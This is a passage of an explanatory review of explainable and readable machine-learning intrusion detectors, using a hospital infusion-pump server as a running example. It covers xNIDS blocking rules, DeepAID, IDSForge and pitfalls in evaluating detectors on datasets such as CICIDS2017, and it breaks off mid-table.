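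These results come from the method's own designers, and the comparison favoured it in some ways. Wei and colleagues searched for good settings for xNIDS but describe no such search for the other methods. xNIDS could also use earlier inputs, which the other methods ignored. Its advantage may come from the history search, the grouping or the tuning, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

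The datasets were also old by 2023. The paper's reference for NSL-KDD dates from 2010, and that dataset lacks the host and protocol details needed for part of the history search. None of the datasets was recorded in a hospital, so the same margins may not appear on traffic from pumps and monitors.

Setting the top-ranked inputs to zero turned only 3 to 8 percent of benign samples into anomalies, so Wei and colleagues instead replaced those inputs with values from the nearest anomalous record. This raised the share to between 22 and 28 percent. The new test is more sensitive, but a record assembled from two others may describe traffic that could never occur.

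### Altered traffic that breaks protocol rules

The same difficulty affects the altered copies that xNIDS uses to build an explanation. Wei and colleagues say the feature groups make these copies more reliable, but sparse group lasso only penalises coefficients and does not stop xNIDS from creating a UDP packet with TCP flags.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much such records can matter. They built a version of LIME that repairs each altered record before the detector scores it, so that TCP flags are zero in other protocols and a statistic's maximum is at least its mean. They compared this version with standard LIME on 12 combinations of dataset and detector, but did not test xNIDS.

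In six of the 12 cases, standard LIME named the same top inputs on every run, which looks like perfect stability. The average overlap for the repaired version was only 0.575 in those six. A measure of faithfulness also changed sign in five of the 12. The repaired version also samples records differently, so the repair may not account for the whole change. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about the stability figures for xNIDS, because the choice of altered records can make an explanation look more stable.

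El-Mahmoud and colleagues also proved that if an explanation method queries only traffic that obeys the declared rules, two detectors that respond identically to such traffic get the same explanation. A method that queries impossible traffic can give them different explanations, even though they would treat every real packet the same way.

### From an explanation to a blocking rule

An explanation can show that TCP, a port and an address mattered to the detector's decision without settling what to block. Blocking all TCP traffic would stop the attack but also nearly all other traffic. If the hospital blocked only the exact flow, the attacker could open another, and the list of rules would soon grow very long. Wei and colleagues therefore have the software choose whether each rule covers one flow, one host or several hosts.

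The software chooses the scope of a blocking rule largely by counting packets. Among the inputs behind the alarm, it counts the packets that share each source address, hardware address, port or protocol, and finds the largest count. If that count belongs to a port or protocol, the software treats the attack as coming from several hosts. If it belongs to one host, the software checks the important inputs in the explanation. If those include several protocols or ports, the rule covers the whole host. Otherwise, it covers a single flow.

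The hospital then decides how far to trust the result by setting one of three blocking strategies:

- Passive blocking drops only the flows judged malicious, even if the software chose the host as the scope.
- Assertive blocking follows the chosen scope.
- Aggressive blocking drops all traffic from the host, even if the software chose a single flow.

Network staff can also whitelist critical services, which exempts their traffic from every other rule. Each rule stops applying after a timeout. In one example, an alarm about requests to open connections leads to a rule that drops everything from the source address, with a timeout of 600, which is ten minutes in OpenFlow, a system for controlling network switches. According to the paper, three other tools, iptables, pfSense and Squid, do not accept a custom timeout from xNIDS. A hospital that uses one of them would need another way to lift the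 block.

### What each choice does to the pump server

Suppose the software attributes the pump server's alarm to the server itself, which is the source of the new connection. Applying the three strategies to each scope gives these results:

| Scope | Passive | Assertive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flow | Stops the new connection | Stops the new connection | Disconnects the server |
| One host | Stops the new connection | Disconnects the server | Disconnects the server |
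| Several hosts | Stops the selected flows of each host | Stops the selected flows of each host | Disconnects every selected host |

Disconnecting the server cuts every pump off from new orders and updated dose limits. Blocking only the new connection keeps the pumps connected to the server, and if the address turns out to belong to the manufacturer, the hospital has lost only a support connection.

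Under assertive blocking, a small difference in the explanation can decide between these outcomes. If only the new connection is important, the rule covers one flow. But if the history search shows that the earlier software update is important too, and the server downloaded it through a different port, the explanation contains two ports. The software then applies the rule to the whole host, which disconnects the server. The more complete explanation therefore produces a more dangerous rule.

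A rule for several hosts could also affect the pumps. Suppose the inputs behind the alarm include 12 packets from the server and two from each of 20 pumps, all using TCP. The largest count for one host is 12, while the count for TCP is 52. By the counting method above, the software would classify the alarm as involving several hosts, and even a passive rule could drop the pumps' flows. The history search should remove the pumps' packets if they don't affect the score, so the patients' equipment would depend on that step working.

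A rule must also target the right machine. In the examples that Wei and colleagues give, the source address usually belongs to the attacker or an infected device, but here it belongs to a server that the hospital needs. A rule that dropped traffic to the outside address would stop the suspicious connection without affecting the pumps. An intruder might also exploit aggressive blocking by forging packets that appear to come from the pump server, so that the hospital's defences disconnect it.

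Whitelisting the server would protect the pumps but would also leave a real intruder's connection open. The rule format lets an entry specify both a source and a destination, so a narrower entry could exempt only the traffic between the server and the pumps. Somebody who knows which links patients depend on has to write that entry before the alarm, because nothing in the traffic shows that a server is critical to care.

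A ten-minute timeout would limit the harm from a mistaken block, but it would also let an intruder reconnect afterward unless the detector raised another alarm.

### How accurate the rules were

Wei and colleagues tested the rules on five kinds of attack, using the Kitsune and CIC-DoS2017 datasets. NSL-KDD had too little information about the traffic to produce rules. They then corrected some of the detectors' errors, a step they call troubleshooting, and measured the blocking again. The figures apply only while the rules are active.

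| Strategy | Malicious traffic blocked, before corrections | Benign traffic blocked, before corrections | Benign traffic blocked, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 74.28% | 0.32% | Under 0.04% |
| Assertive | 95.72% | 1.46% | Under 0.04% |
| Aggressive | 97.34% | No average given | At most 0.2% |

Passive blocking missed about a quarter of the malicious traffic, because an infected machine can continue its attack through another protocol. Assertive blocking caught most of that traffic but stopped over four times as much benign traffic before the corrections. Aggressive blocking added less than two percentage points, and Wei and colleagues advise against it except during an intense attack.

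These percentages do not show what the blocked traffic was for, and even 0.04 percent of benign traffic could include the link between a server and its pumps.

The corrections show more clearly what an explanation can and cannot do about a false alarm. Wei and colleagues sorted the benign samples that had triggered alarms into three groups:

| Source of the false alarm | Flagged before | Blocked before | Flagged after | Blocked after |
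|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic from an infected host | 137,583 | 136,425 | 137,583 | 0 |
| Disturbed traffic from a benign host | 45,744 | 44,371 | 16,012 | 15,369 |
| Benign traffic new to the detector | 35,676 | 35,562 | 1,192 | 1,141 |

Before the corrections, the rules blocked about 99 percent of all these samples. The software explains a false alarm and writes a rule from it just as it would for a real one. If the explanation is faithful, the rule blocks the harmless traffic more precisely.

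For infected hosts, Wei and colleagues used passive rules that blocked the attack and left the host's harmless traffic alone. The detector still raised all 137,583 false alarms, but none led to blocking. For disturbed traffic, they proposed training the detector on deliberately disturbed examples, which removed about 65 percent of the wrongful blocks. For unfamiliar traffic, they retrained the detector with additional data, which removed about 97 percent. The paper does not describe keeping the retraining data separate from the test traffic, and any overlap would make the 97 percent figure less meaningful.

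If the manufacturer had only moved its support service, the pump server's alarm would fall under unfamiliar traffic. An explanation that ranked the new destination first could help an engineer recognise the mistake and add examples of the new traffic to the training data. But the server would already have lost its connection, because the software usually produced an explanation in under 0.6 seconds and a rule in another 0.025 seconds.

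The blocking results also provide little evidence about whether the explanations are faithful. Wei and colleagues compared their rules with those of FIRMA, an older tool that blocks whole hosts, and found that FIRMA performed about as well as their aggressive strategy before corrections. They did not run LIME or LRP explanations through the same rule generator, so the low rate of wrongful blocking may be due more to the rules' narrow scopes than to better explanations. *IDSForge* (2026) avoids the separate step by learning rules from benign flows and using them as the detector.

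Wei and colleagues also tested 600 attack samples that they had modified to avoid detection. Between 33 and 53 percent evaded the detector, depending on the type of modification. They call this "relatively robust", but a one-in-three chance might be enough for an intruder. These rates also don't show whether an intruder could manipulate an explanation to produce a harmful rule.

### DeepAID and the nearest normal record

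A detector such as Kitsune has no examples of attacks to compare an alarm with. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation should therefore show why the detector did not treat a record as normal. The method searches for a similar record that the detector does treat as normal, called a reference, and explains the alarm by the differences between the two.

For a table of traffic statistics, the search minimises

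‖x* − x°‖₂ + λ‖x* − x°‖₀, subject to E(x*) < t

x° is the anomalous record and x* is the reference. The first term is the straight-line distance between them. The second counts how many inputs differ, and λ sets the penalty for each difference. E is the reconstruction error and t is the alarm threshold, so the reference must be a record that would not raise an alarm.

Suppose a detector has learned that the pump server normally sends and receives similar amounts of data, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It rebuilds each record by replacing both amounts with their average. Tonight the server sent 0.9 and received 0.3, so both rebuilt values are 0.6 and the error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With a threshold of 0.02, a record counts as normal if the two amounts are less than 0.2 apart.

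The search can reach that boundary by lowering the amount sent to about 0.5, a distance of 0.4. It can also lower the amount sent to about 0.7 and raise the amount received to about 0.5, a distance of 0.28. If λ is 0.2, the distance plus the penalty is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.60 for changing one input and 0.28 + 0.4 = 0.68 for changing both, so the search changes only the amount sent. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.50 and 0.48, so it changes both.

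Raising the amount received to about 0.7 would count as the same size of change as lowering the amount sent to 0.5. One explanation would be that the server sent too much, and the other that it received too little. Both are correct about this detector, but only the first would make an analyst think of stolen data.

Finding the best reference takes too long when there are many inputs, so DeepAID approximates it. It uses gradients to move the record towards something normal, keeps the change with the greatest effect, restores the other inputs to their original values, and repeats the process. Once the error is just below the threshold, reducing it further brings no gain, so the reference stays close to the boundary between normal and anomalous.

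DeepAID finds counterfactual explanations for detectors that have never trained on attacks. For each alarm, it searches for a suitable baseline, which an engineer using integrated gradients would have to choose. The baseline is normal only in the sense that the detector accepts it, and the detector also accepts attacks it fails to detect.

Han and colleagues adapted the search to DeepLog, which predicts the next event in a system log and raises an alarm when an unlikely event follows. The adapted method determines whether the last event or the events before it are out of place. It attributes the alarm to the last event if changing the earlier ones would do little to make that event more likely and the model had given a different event a high probability. The explanation then shows the event that occurred and the one the model expected. A detector for misuse of patient records could use the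 same form of explanation, because an access log is also a sequence of events.

A second program, Distiller, runs alongside the detector and stores explanations together with the analysts' judgements of them. An analyst who finds that the pump server's new address is legitimate could record that judgement, and Distiller could use it when a similar explanation appears. DeepAID, like xNIDS, was tested by its designers. Han and colleagues report that reusing judgements in this way can reduce false alarms, and that DeepAID's explanations were more faithful, stable and robust than those of earlier methods, and quicker to produce.

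Wei and colleagues object that DeepAID treats inputs as independent and explains only Kitsune's neural networks, leaving out the earlier stage that turns packets into statistics. The first objection seems too strong. The better a detector has learned that packet and byte counts rise together, the worse it will rebuild a record that breaks this pattern, and the more likely the search is to reject that record as a reference. The second objection matters more to an analyst, because a difference in a statistic does not identify the packets that caused it. Wei and colleagues did not include DeepAID in their comparison, so their results do not show which method is more faithful.

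### EXP-SEC and overlapping groups

*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework for tracing an alarm back to particular traffic. A forensic module first isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alarm. An explanation module then scores the inputs, and a final module translates the result into terms that analysts use.

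The explanation module lets an input belong to several groups and gives some groups more importance than others. Overlapping groups could help with Kitsune, which calculates the same 23 statistics over each of five time windows. The average packet size over the shortest window could belong both with the other statistics for that window and with the average packet sizes for the other four. The first grouping would help an analyst see when the traffic became unusual, and the second would show in what way. xNIDS allows each input only one group, so an engineer has to choose between these groupings.

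Kumar and Thing report that EXP-SEC did better than xNIDS on measures of how useful the groups were, including measures that account for overlaps, and about as well on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability. Measures that reward overlapping groups were likely to favour EXP-SEC, because xNIDS cannot represent such groups. Descriptive accuracy matters more for faithfulness, and the similar results on it give no sign that EXP-SEC describes the detector's reasons any better.

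The translation could still help the analyst. The pump server's alarm might come with a sentence saying that the server had sent unusually large packets to an address it had never contacted, instead of a high score for a group of packet-size statistics. But each step of the translation can introduce a mistake, and removing inputs and rerunning the detector would not catch it, because that test checks only the scores. Kumar and Thing's demonstration on one detector shows what an analyst would read, but not whether it leads to a better decision about the server.

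## Detectors whose rules can be read directly

The explanation methods described so far leave the detector unchanged and add a second program to explain its output. A readable detector doesn't need one, because a person can follow its decision rule. If the pump server's alarm came from the rule "new destination, and no update on the maintenance schedule", the analyst would read the same test that the software applied. When a second program explains a black box, someone has to check that its explanation matches the calculation that made the decision.

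### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2019) that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well.

A post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it reproduced everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with a detector on 90 percent of flows, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the analyst doesn't know whether a given alarm is one of them.

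An explanation can match a model's outputs and still use different inputs, so agreement on outputs is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists modeled its scores using race among other inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that it may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

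Rudin's second premise is that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains.

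She also gives a technical reason to expect this. On a finite dataset, many different models usually reach nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model.

An incomplete account can still be true, so the first premise proves less than it seems to. "With a familiar destination, the score would have been 0.30" is exactly right about the three-input detector used earlier, though it omits most of what that detector does. Rudin's argument works best against an explanation that stands in for the whole model, such as a surrogate tree. She also objects that a partial account may omit too much to make sense, but that depends on what the reader needs to know.

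The second premise is a generalisation from experience, and it applies better to flow records than to raw packets. Under the Rashomon argument, a readable model is likely but not certain to exist, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can be computationally hard. Two models with equal accuracy on a test set may also classify rare attacks or another hospital's traffic differently.

One objection to readable rules in security is that intruders can evade rules they have read. Rudin answers that people can usually game a system only if its designers chose poor measures. A well-designed credit score, for example, should improve only when a person becomes more creditworthy. Rudin's answer holds for rules that detect something an attack requires. An intruder who steals records has to send data out, but can evade a rule about large packets by sending small ones. A hospital could reasonably show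 its rules to analysts and outside examiners without publishing them.

### Four readable forms

A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. One for the pump server might first check whether a flow's destination is new. If it isn't, the tree labels the flow benign. If it is, the tree checks whether the server sent more than 5 megabytes, and labels the flow an attack if so.

A rule list applies its rules in order, and the first match decides:

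- If the destination is new and the server sent more than 5 megabytes, label the flow an attack.
- Otherwise, if the destination is new and the schedule lists no update, label it an attack.
- Otherwise, label it benign.

Software can learn such a list by minimising the share of records it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. If attacks are rare, say 100 malicious flows in a million, labelling everything benign gives an error of 0.01 percent, so no rule could lower it by a full point. Engineers would have to count missed attacks more heavily or train on data with a larger share of attacks.

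An additive model gives each input its own contribution and adds them up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

A generalized additive model has the form g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), where E[y] is the expected output, g is a fixed function such as the logarithm of the odds, β₀ is a starting value, and fⱼ is a curve for input xⱼ that a person can plot and inspect. *InterpretML* (2019) describes a version called the explainable boosting machine, which learns the curves by adjusting one at a time, in rotation and in very small steps. Simpler versions add up whole-number points, such as 2 for a new destination and −2 for a scheduled update.

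Additive models fit poorly when inputs interact. In the three-input detector, a high connection rate alone multiplied the odds by about 6.3, and a new destination alone by about 3.4. An additive model that matched both figures would give a probability of 0.53 when both were present, while the detector gave 0.85. Engineers can add a separate term for the pair, but this adds another table for the reader to study.

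Fuzzy rules avoid sharp cut-offs. The tree above puts 4.9 and 5.1 megabytes on opposite sides of a cut-off, whereas a fuzzy rule can treat 5.1 megabytes as 0.55 "high" and 0.45 "low". If "high" leads to a score of 0.9 and "low" to 0.1, the combined score is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54.

### Why SHAP does not make XGBoost readable

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors from the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Like other tree ensembles, it is opaque even though a person could read each individual tree. *XAI-XGBoost* (2025) adds SHAP and LIME to an XGBoost detector for medical devices and presents the result as transparent. Varol and Karakaya likewise write that explainable AI aims to turn a black box into a "transparent, accountable white box".

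*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the best argument for combining tree-based detectors with SHAP. Software can use the structure of the trees to calculate SHAP values exactly instead of estimating them, which makes the explanation easier to defend in an investigation. Exact calculation removes sampling error, but the values still depend on the baseline and don't contain the detector's rule.

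A rule that requires both a large transfer and a new destination can get the same SHAP values as a rule that requires only one of them, as in the earlier example. Anyone who read the two rules would see the difference immediately, but with XGBoost they would have to read hundreds of trees together.

### IDSForge: a neural network that produces rules

*IDSForge*, from October 2026, uses a neural network to learn rules and then runs the rules without the network. The network trains only on benign traffic. For each benign flow, it outputs a lower and an upper bound for every input, which together form a box around the flow. It also selects which inputs the rule needs to mention. In the paper's example, an encrypted web flow with 14 forward packets and a mean packet length of 512 bytes produces this rule:

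430 ≤ mean packet length ≤ 610 and 9 ≤ forward packets ≤ 22

If the boxes are too narrow, harmless variations will raise alarms, and if they are too wide, attacks will fit inside. Training therefore balances several objectives. The network must be able to rebuild the original flow from any point in its box, which ties the box to that flow. Another objective penalises narrow intervals. A third, which favours small boxes around dense traffic, minimises

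V / (N + ε)

where V is the box's volume, N is the number of benign flows inside, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A box with a volume of 0.04 and 20 flows gives about 0.002. Enlarging it to 0.10 to take in five more flows gives 0.004, so this objective favours the smaller box. Two further objectives keep the bounds stable and spread the slack across the inputs. When the researchers removed the density objective, the F1 score fell by 27.5 percentage points.

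A compiler then replaces overlapping boxes with fewer boxes that cover the same region, and translates them into rules for Suricata, an existing intrusion detection program. Each server has its own rules, and a flow raises an alarm unless it matches at least one of its server's rules. The alarm shows the nearest rule and the conditions that the flow violated. For a flow with 14 forward packets and a mean length of 900 bytes, the analyst might see that the mean length exceeded the limit of 610 bytes.

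The researchers compared IDSForge with nine other detectors on six datasets. The table gives F1 scores for IDSForge and three of the others. Like IDSForge, Kitsune and ContraMTD learn only from benign traffic, while ET-BERT learns from labelled attacks.

| Dataset | IDSForge | Kitsune | ContraMTD | ET-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.65% | 54.99% | 94.14% | 99.63% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.89% | 82.42% | 94.82% | 97.49% |
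| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 98.97% | 76.11% | 94.17% | 94.89% |
| TON-IoT | 99.48% | 79.48% | 93.42% | 98.36% |
| Kitsune's dataset | 99.15% | 84.72% | 92.19% | 97.69% |
| CICIoT2023 | 98.79% | 78.36% | 92.88% | 96.72% |

On CIC-IDS2017, the best surrogate model of an ordinary autoencoder agreed with it on 94.75 percent of flows, while a tree from TRUSTEE agreed on only 50.71 percent. IDSForge's rules agree with its detector 100 percent of the time by definition, because they are the detector. After training on one day of benign traffic, IDSForge reached an F1 score of 97.55 percent on a week of attacks. In Suricata, it handled 7.8 gigabits per second, with F1 scores 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than in the offline tests.

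The designers ran these tests themselves, and none of the datasets came from a hospital. The main results also come from a 9:1 split of each dataset, which can put very similar flows in both the training and test sets. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge wrongly flagged 0.34 percent of benign flows. In the hospital with a million flows a day and 100 malicious ones, that rate would produce about 3,400 false alarms a day, and only about 3 percent of all alarms would be real.

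When false alarms on a server exceed 1 percent, the software generates artificial benign flows from the existing rules, adds the flows that staff have confirmed as harmless, and retrains the network. Every flow that passed before the update still passes afterwards, so if an analyst wrongly clears an intruder's connection, later updates won't block it. Staff must then find and delete the rule that allows it, but they can do this without retraining, which is a practical advantage over a deep network.

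### A fuzzy detector for medical devices

*ML-FSID-FIS* (Balhareth, Ilyas and Alkanjr, 2026) presents a much smaller detector for WUSTL-EHMS-2020, the patient-monitoring dataset also used in XMeDNN. Its three inputs are the data rate from the source, the time between packets from the destination, and how much that timing varies. Each can be "low" or "high", so eight rules cover every combination.

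A bell-shaped curve gives the degree to which an input x counts as low or high:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|^(2b))

Here c is the centre of the curve, a its width and b its steepness. A rule is as strong as its weakest condition, so degrees of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 give a strength of 0.6. Every rule has a constant output, and the detector averages these constants, giving stronger rules more weight. It raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold that the researchers chose on separate data.

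Balhareth and colleagues first used four methods to rank 37 inputs. They shortlisted five, including Packet_num, which Ulutas and colleagues identified as a shortcut, but the combination of three they chose did not include it.

The detector wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent of benign records, and 96.3 percent of its alarms were right, but it caught only 46 percent of the attacks. Its accuracy of 93.0 percent is misleading as a measure of attack detection. The published figures imply that about one record in eight was an attack, so labelling every record benign would have given an accuracy of about 87 percent. The reported F1 score of 78.9 percent appears to be an average over attacks and benign traffic. The F1 score for attacks alone, calculated from the other figures, is about 62 percent.

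Even when Balhareth and colleagues lowered the threshold enough to let 15 percent of benign records raise alarms, their detector caught just 64 percent of attacks. Its three inputs and eight rules probably retain too little information. Other readable models may do better, since the paper cites a decision tree with 19 inputs that reached 97.85 percent accuracy on the same dataset, with 3.0 percent false positives. *XAI-XGBoost* reports catching 99.91 percent of attacks, but it used differently prepared data, so the gap between its result and that of Balhareth and colleagues doesn't measure how much detection suffers when rules are kept readable. Balhareth and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single data split and didn't rerun competing detectors under the same conditions.

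The paper lists the conditions of all eight rules but omits their constant outputs. A reader can therefore see that one rule combines high variation, short gaps and a high data rate, but cannot tell whether that rule indicates an attack.

### Whether readable detectors are less accurate

The fairest comparisons train readable models and deep networks on the same records. In *IDSForge*, a single decision tree beat a transformer, a type of deep network, on the same eight inputs. In two older papers, *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System* (2018) and *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection System* (2018), rules or trees also beat a basic neural network, although such networks have improved since.

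In *DeepWeave*, Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the detector also had to name the type of attack. The results below come from training on 5,000 labelled examples of each type.

| Comparison | Tree or rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| *IDSForge*, attack or benign | F1 99.4% | F1 96.3% |
| Saad and colleagues, flows | F1 72.6%, false positives 5.3% | F1 78.9%, false positives 1.3% |
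| Saad and colleagues, packets | F1 88.1%, false positives 2.6% | F1 86.3%, false positives 1.3% |
| *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System* | Accuracy 94.5%, false positives 4.5% | Accuracy 85.2%, false positives 7.4% |
| *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection System* | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 91.9% |

Most of these comparisons don't show the supposed loss of accuracy, but the flow results from Saad and colleagues do. The tree's 6.3-point deficit in F1 score is uncertain, because its score varied by about 5.5 points between training samples. The difference in false positives is clearer and matters more to a hospital. Out of a million benign flows, the tree would wrongly flag about 53,000 and the neural network about 13,000.

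The tree may have won in *IDSForge* partly because the dataset was easy. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that flow statistics separate benign traffic from one kind of attack in CIC-IDS2017 so well that even a linear model scored very high. A tree can also have a high F1 score and still be too long to read. A proper test of Rudin's second premise would limit the tree to perhaps ten rules before comparing it with a deep network.

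Some evidence cited for readable decision trees comes from large tree ensembles. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that tree ensembles beat the best deep model by 0.5 to 1.2 F1 points on four flow datasets. This suggests that flow records don't require deep learning, but a hospital that switched to such an ensemble would still have a detector whose rules can't be read directly.

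DeepWeave combines rules with a neural network. On the flow task it reached an F1 score of 92.1 percent with 0.7 percent false positives, better than either the tree or the network alone. Each alarm comes with the rules that supported it, but the neural network's contribution remains opaque. Because the rules are readable, Saad and colleagues were also able to remove those tied to known quirks of the datasets.

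### Long rule sets, obscure inputs and encrypted traffic

IDSForge produced 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017. As with a large set of signatures, an analyst investigating one alarm needs only one rule, but an engineer checking the whole set would need about 264 hours at one minute per rule. Validation requires checking the whole set because an attack gets through if it fits any one of the boxes.

A rule is also hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. Few ward managers could judge whether high variation in packet timing justifies disconnecting a monitor, and hardly anyone could judge a limit on Kitsune's "radius". Engineers can choose plainer inputs, but may have to give up information that the detector needs. Even a clear rule from IDSForge does not close the semantic gap, because it shows only how a flow differs from normal traffic.

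Rules over raw packets are even harder to interpret. A tree could test whether byte 47 exceeds 112, but that byte may mean different things in different protocols. Single pixels in images are similarly meaningless, and Rudin describes networks that instead compare parts of a picture with training examples, such as the head of a particular bird. A detector could compare stretches of packets in the same way, but encrypted content looks random, so the matching examples would mean nothing to an analyst. Rules over flow statistics avoid this problem but can miss an attack hidden inside a session of normal size and timing, so the IDSForge researchers plan to add content inspection.

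## Why a high test score does not validate a detector

Validating a detector requires showing that it works for the right reasons in the place where it runs, and a test score alone cannot show this. Engineers usually train the detector on part of a dataset and count how often its outputs match the labels on the rest. A high score means that the detector can classify records from that dataset, but it does not show whether the detector recognises attacks or relies on an artefact of how the data was produced.

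Suppose engineers stage attacks on a copy of the pump server from a laptop in another building, while the ordinary traffic comes from the server's own floor. The attack packets cross one router, which lowers their time-to-live counter to 63, while nearly all the ordinary packets arrive with 64. A rule that raises an alarm at 63 could then label 99 percent of the test flows correctly. In the hospital, the same rule would miss an intruder who had taken over a computer on the server's floor and would raise an alarm every time a doctor connected from the other building.

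### Shortcuts, leakage, wrong labels and change

The time-to-live is a shortcut here because it predicts the label only because of where the engineers put the laptop. Shortcuts are likely in staged data, since the attacking machine nearly always differs from the others in something besides the attack, such as its operating system or the hours it is switched on. In the patient-monitoring dataset that Ulutas and colleagues examined, a record's position in the file helped reveal whether it was an attack.

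Leakage happens when information from the test records reaches the detector during training. A program that scans a network may send 1,000 almost identical requests. If engineers split the records 70/30 at random, about 700 of these requests go into the training data and 300 into the test data, and the detector can score well on the test by recognising near copies. Alani and colleagues made the problem worse by duplicating attack records before they split the data. Engineers also leak information when they choose the alarm threshold that gives the best result on the test records.

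Wrong labels can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose an infected workstation attacks the pump server for an hour, and the engineers label everything the workstation sends in that hour as an attack. The workstation also checks the time with a clock server every few minutes, so the detector learns to raise an alarm at time checks. The test labels contain the same mistake, so the detector's score goes up when it flags these harmless checks.

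Traffic also changes after the engineers record it. An update may make the pumps report every ten seconds instead of every minute, which a detector trained on last year's traffic could mistake for a flooding attack. If the engineers mix old and new records before splitting them, the detector trains on some of the new reports and the problem won't show up in the test. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic is closer to real use.

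### How common these mistakes are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) listed ten pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* and looked for them in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade. Two reviewers read each paper, and they found at least three of the pitfalls in every one.

Data that did not represent the real problem was the most common flaw, at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers. Leakage came next, at 73 percent, and more than half of the papers relied at least partly on laboratory tests alone. The reviewers identified clear shortcuts in only 20 percent, but this figure may be too low, because they often couldn't tell whether a model used shortcuts when the paper made no attempt to explain its decisions. The papers discussed only 22 percent of their flaws.

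The 30 papers were a selection, and only four dealt with network intrusion detection, so the percentages do not apply directly to intrusion detectors. However, Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one of the pitfalls.

Arp and colleagues also tested how much one of these mistakes could matter, using Kitsune and its recording of the Mirai botnet. They built a very simple competitor that counts the packets in each ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count falls outside these limits:

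Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

In normal traffic, a quarter of the windows have packet counts below Q₁, and a quarter have counts above Q₃. If Q₁ is 100 packets and Q₃ is 140, the limits are 40 and 200. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this rule caught 99.6 percent of the attack traffic, while Kitsune's ensemble of neural networks caught 88.2 percent.

The rule did so well because the attack is easy to spot in the recording. Traffic surges when the attack starts, and all benign activity seems to stop at the same moment. Arp and colleagues do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. But anyone who had tried the simple rule first would have seen that a high score on this recording is weak evidence that a detector works well.

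### Errors in CICIDS2017 and what later work corrected

Many of the detectors described so far were tested on CICIDS2017, which has faults. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), the dataset's makers recorded traffic from 3 to 7 July 2017 and turned it into flow records with the program CICFlowMeter. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that users of this dataset and its 2018 successor later reported duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems.

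Some of the errors come from CICFlowMeter itself. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes a timing flaw that made the program end TCP connections wrongly, along with miscalculated statistics and misidentified protocols. Closing a record too early can split one connection into two records. If the connection belonged to an attack, its last few packets may then form a separate record that is labeled as an attack but looks like the normal end of a connection.

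In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen documented errors in how the CICIDS2017 flows were built and labelled, and released corrected data. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to the 2018 dataset, and improved versions of both datasets are now available. A score on CICIDS2017 therefore means little unless the researchers state which version they used.

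In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 18 percent of the complete flow records in the improved version (384,774 of 2,099,971) because they were exact duplicates or had the same values as a record with a different label. Zaro also dropped the addresses, ports and timestamps that a detector could use as shortcuts. The improved version marks some flows as attempted attacks, and Zaro followed its makers' advice to count these as benign. This choice shows that a "correct" label can depend on what people want the detector to find.

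Zaro then trained four detectors and set each one's threshold to allow 1 percent false positives. In the ordinary test, the training data included every kind of attack in the test data. In a harder test, Zaro removed one family of attacks, such as port scans, from the training data and checked whether the detector still caught it. He did this for six families and averaged the results. For three of the detectors, he also ran both tests using the earliest 70 percent of the traffic for training and the rest for testing.

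| Detector | Known attacks, random split | Known attacks, later traffic | Unseen attacks, random split | Unseen attacks, later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
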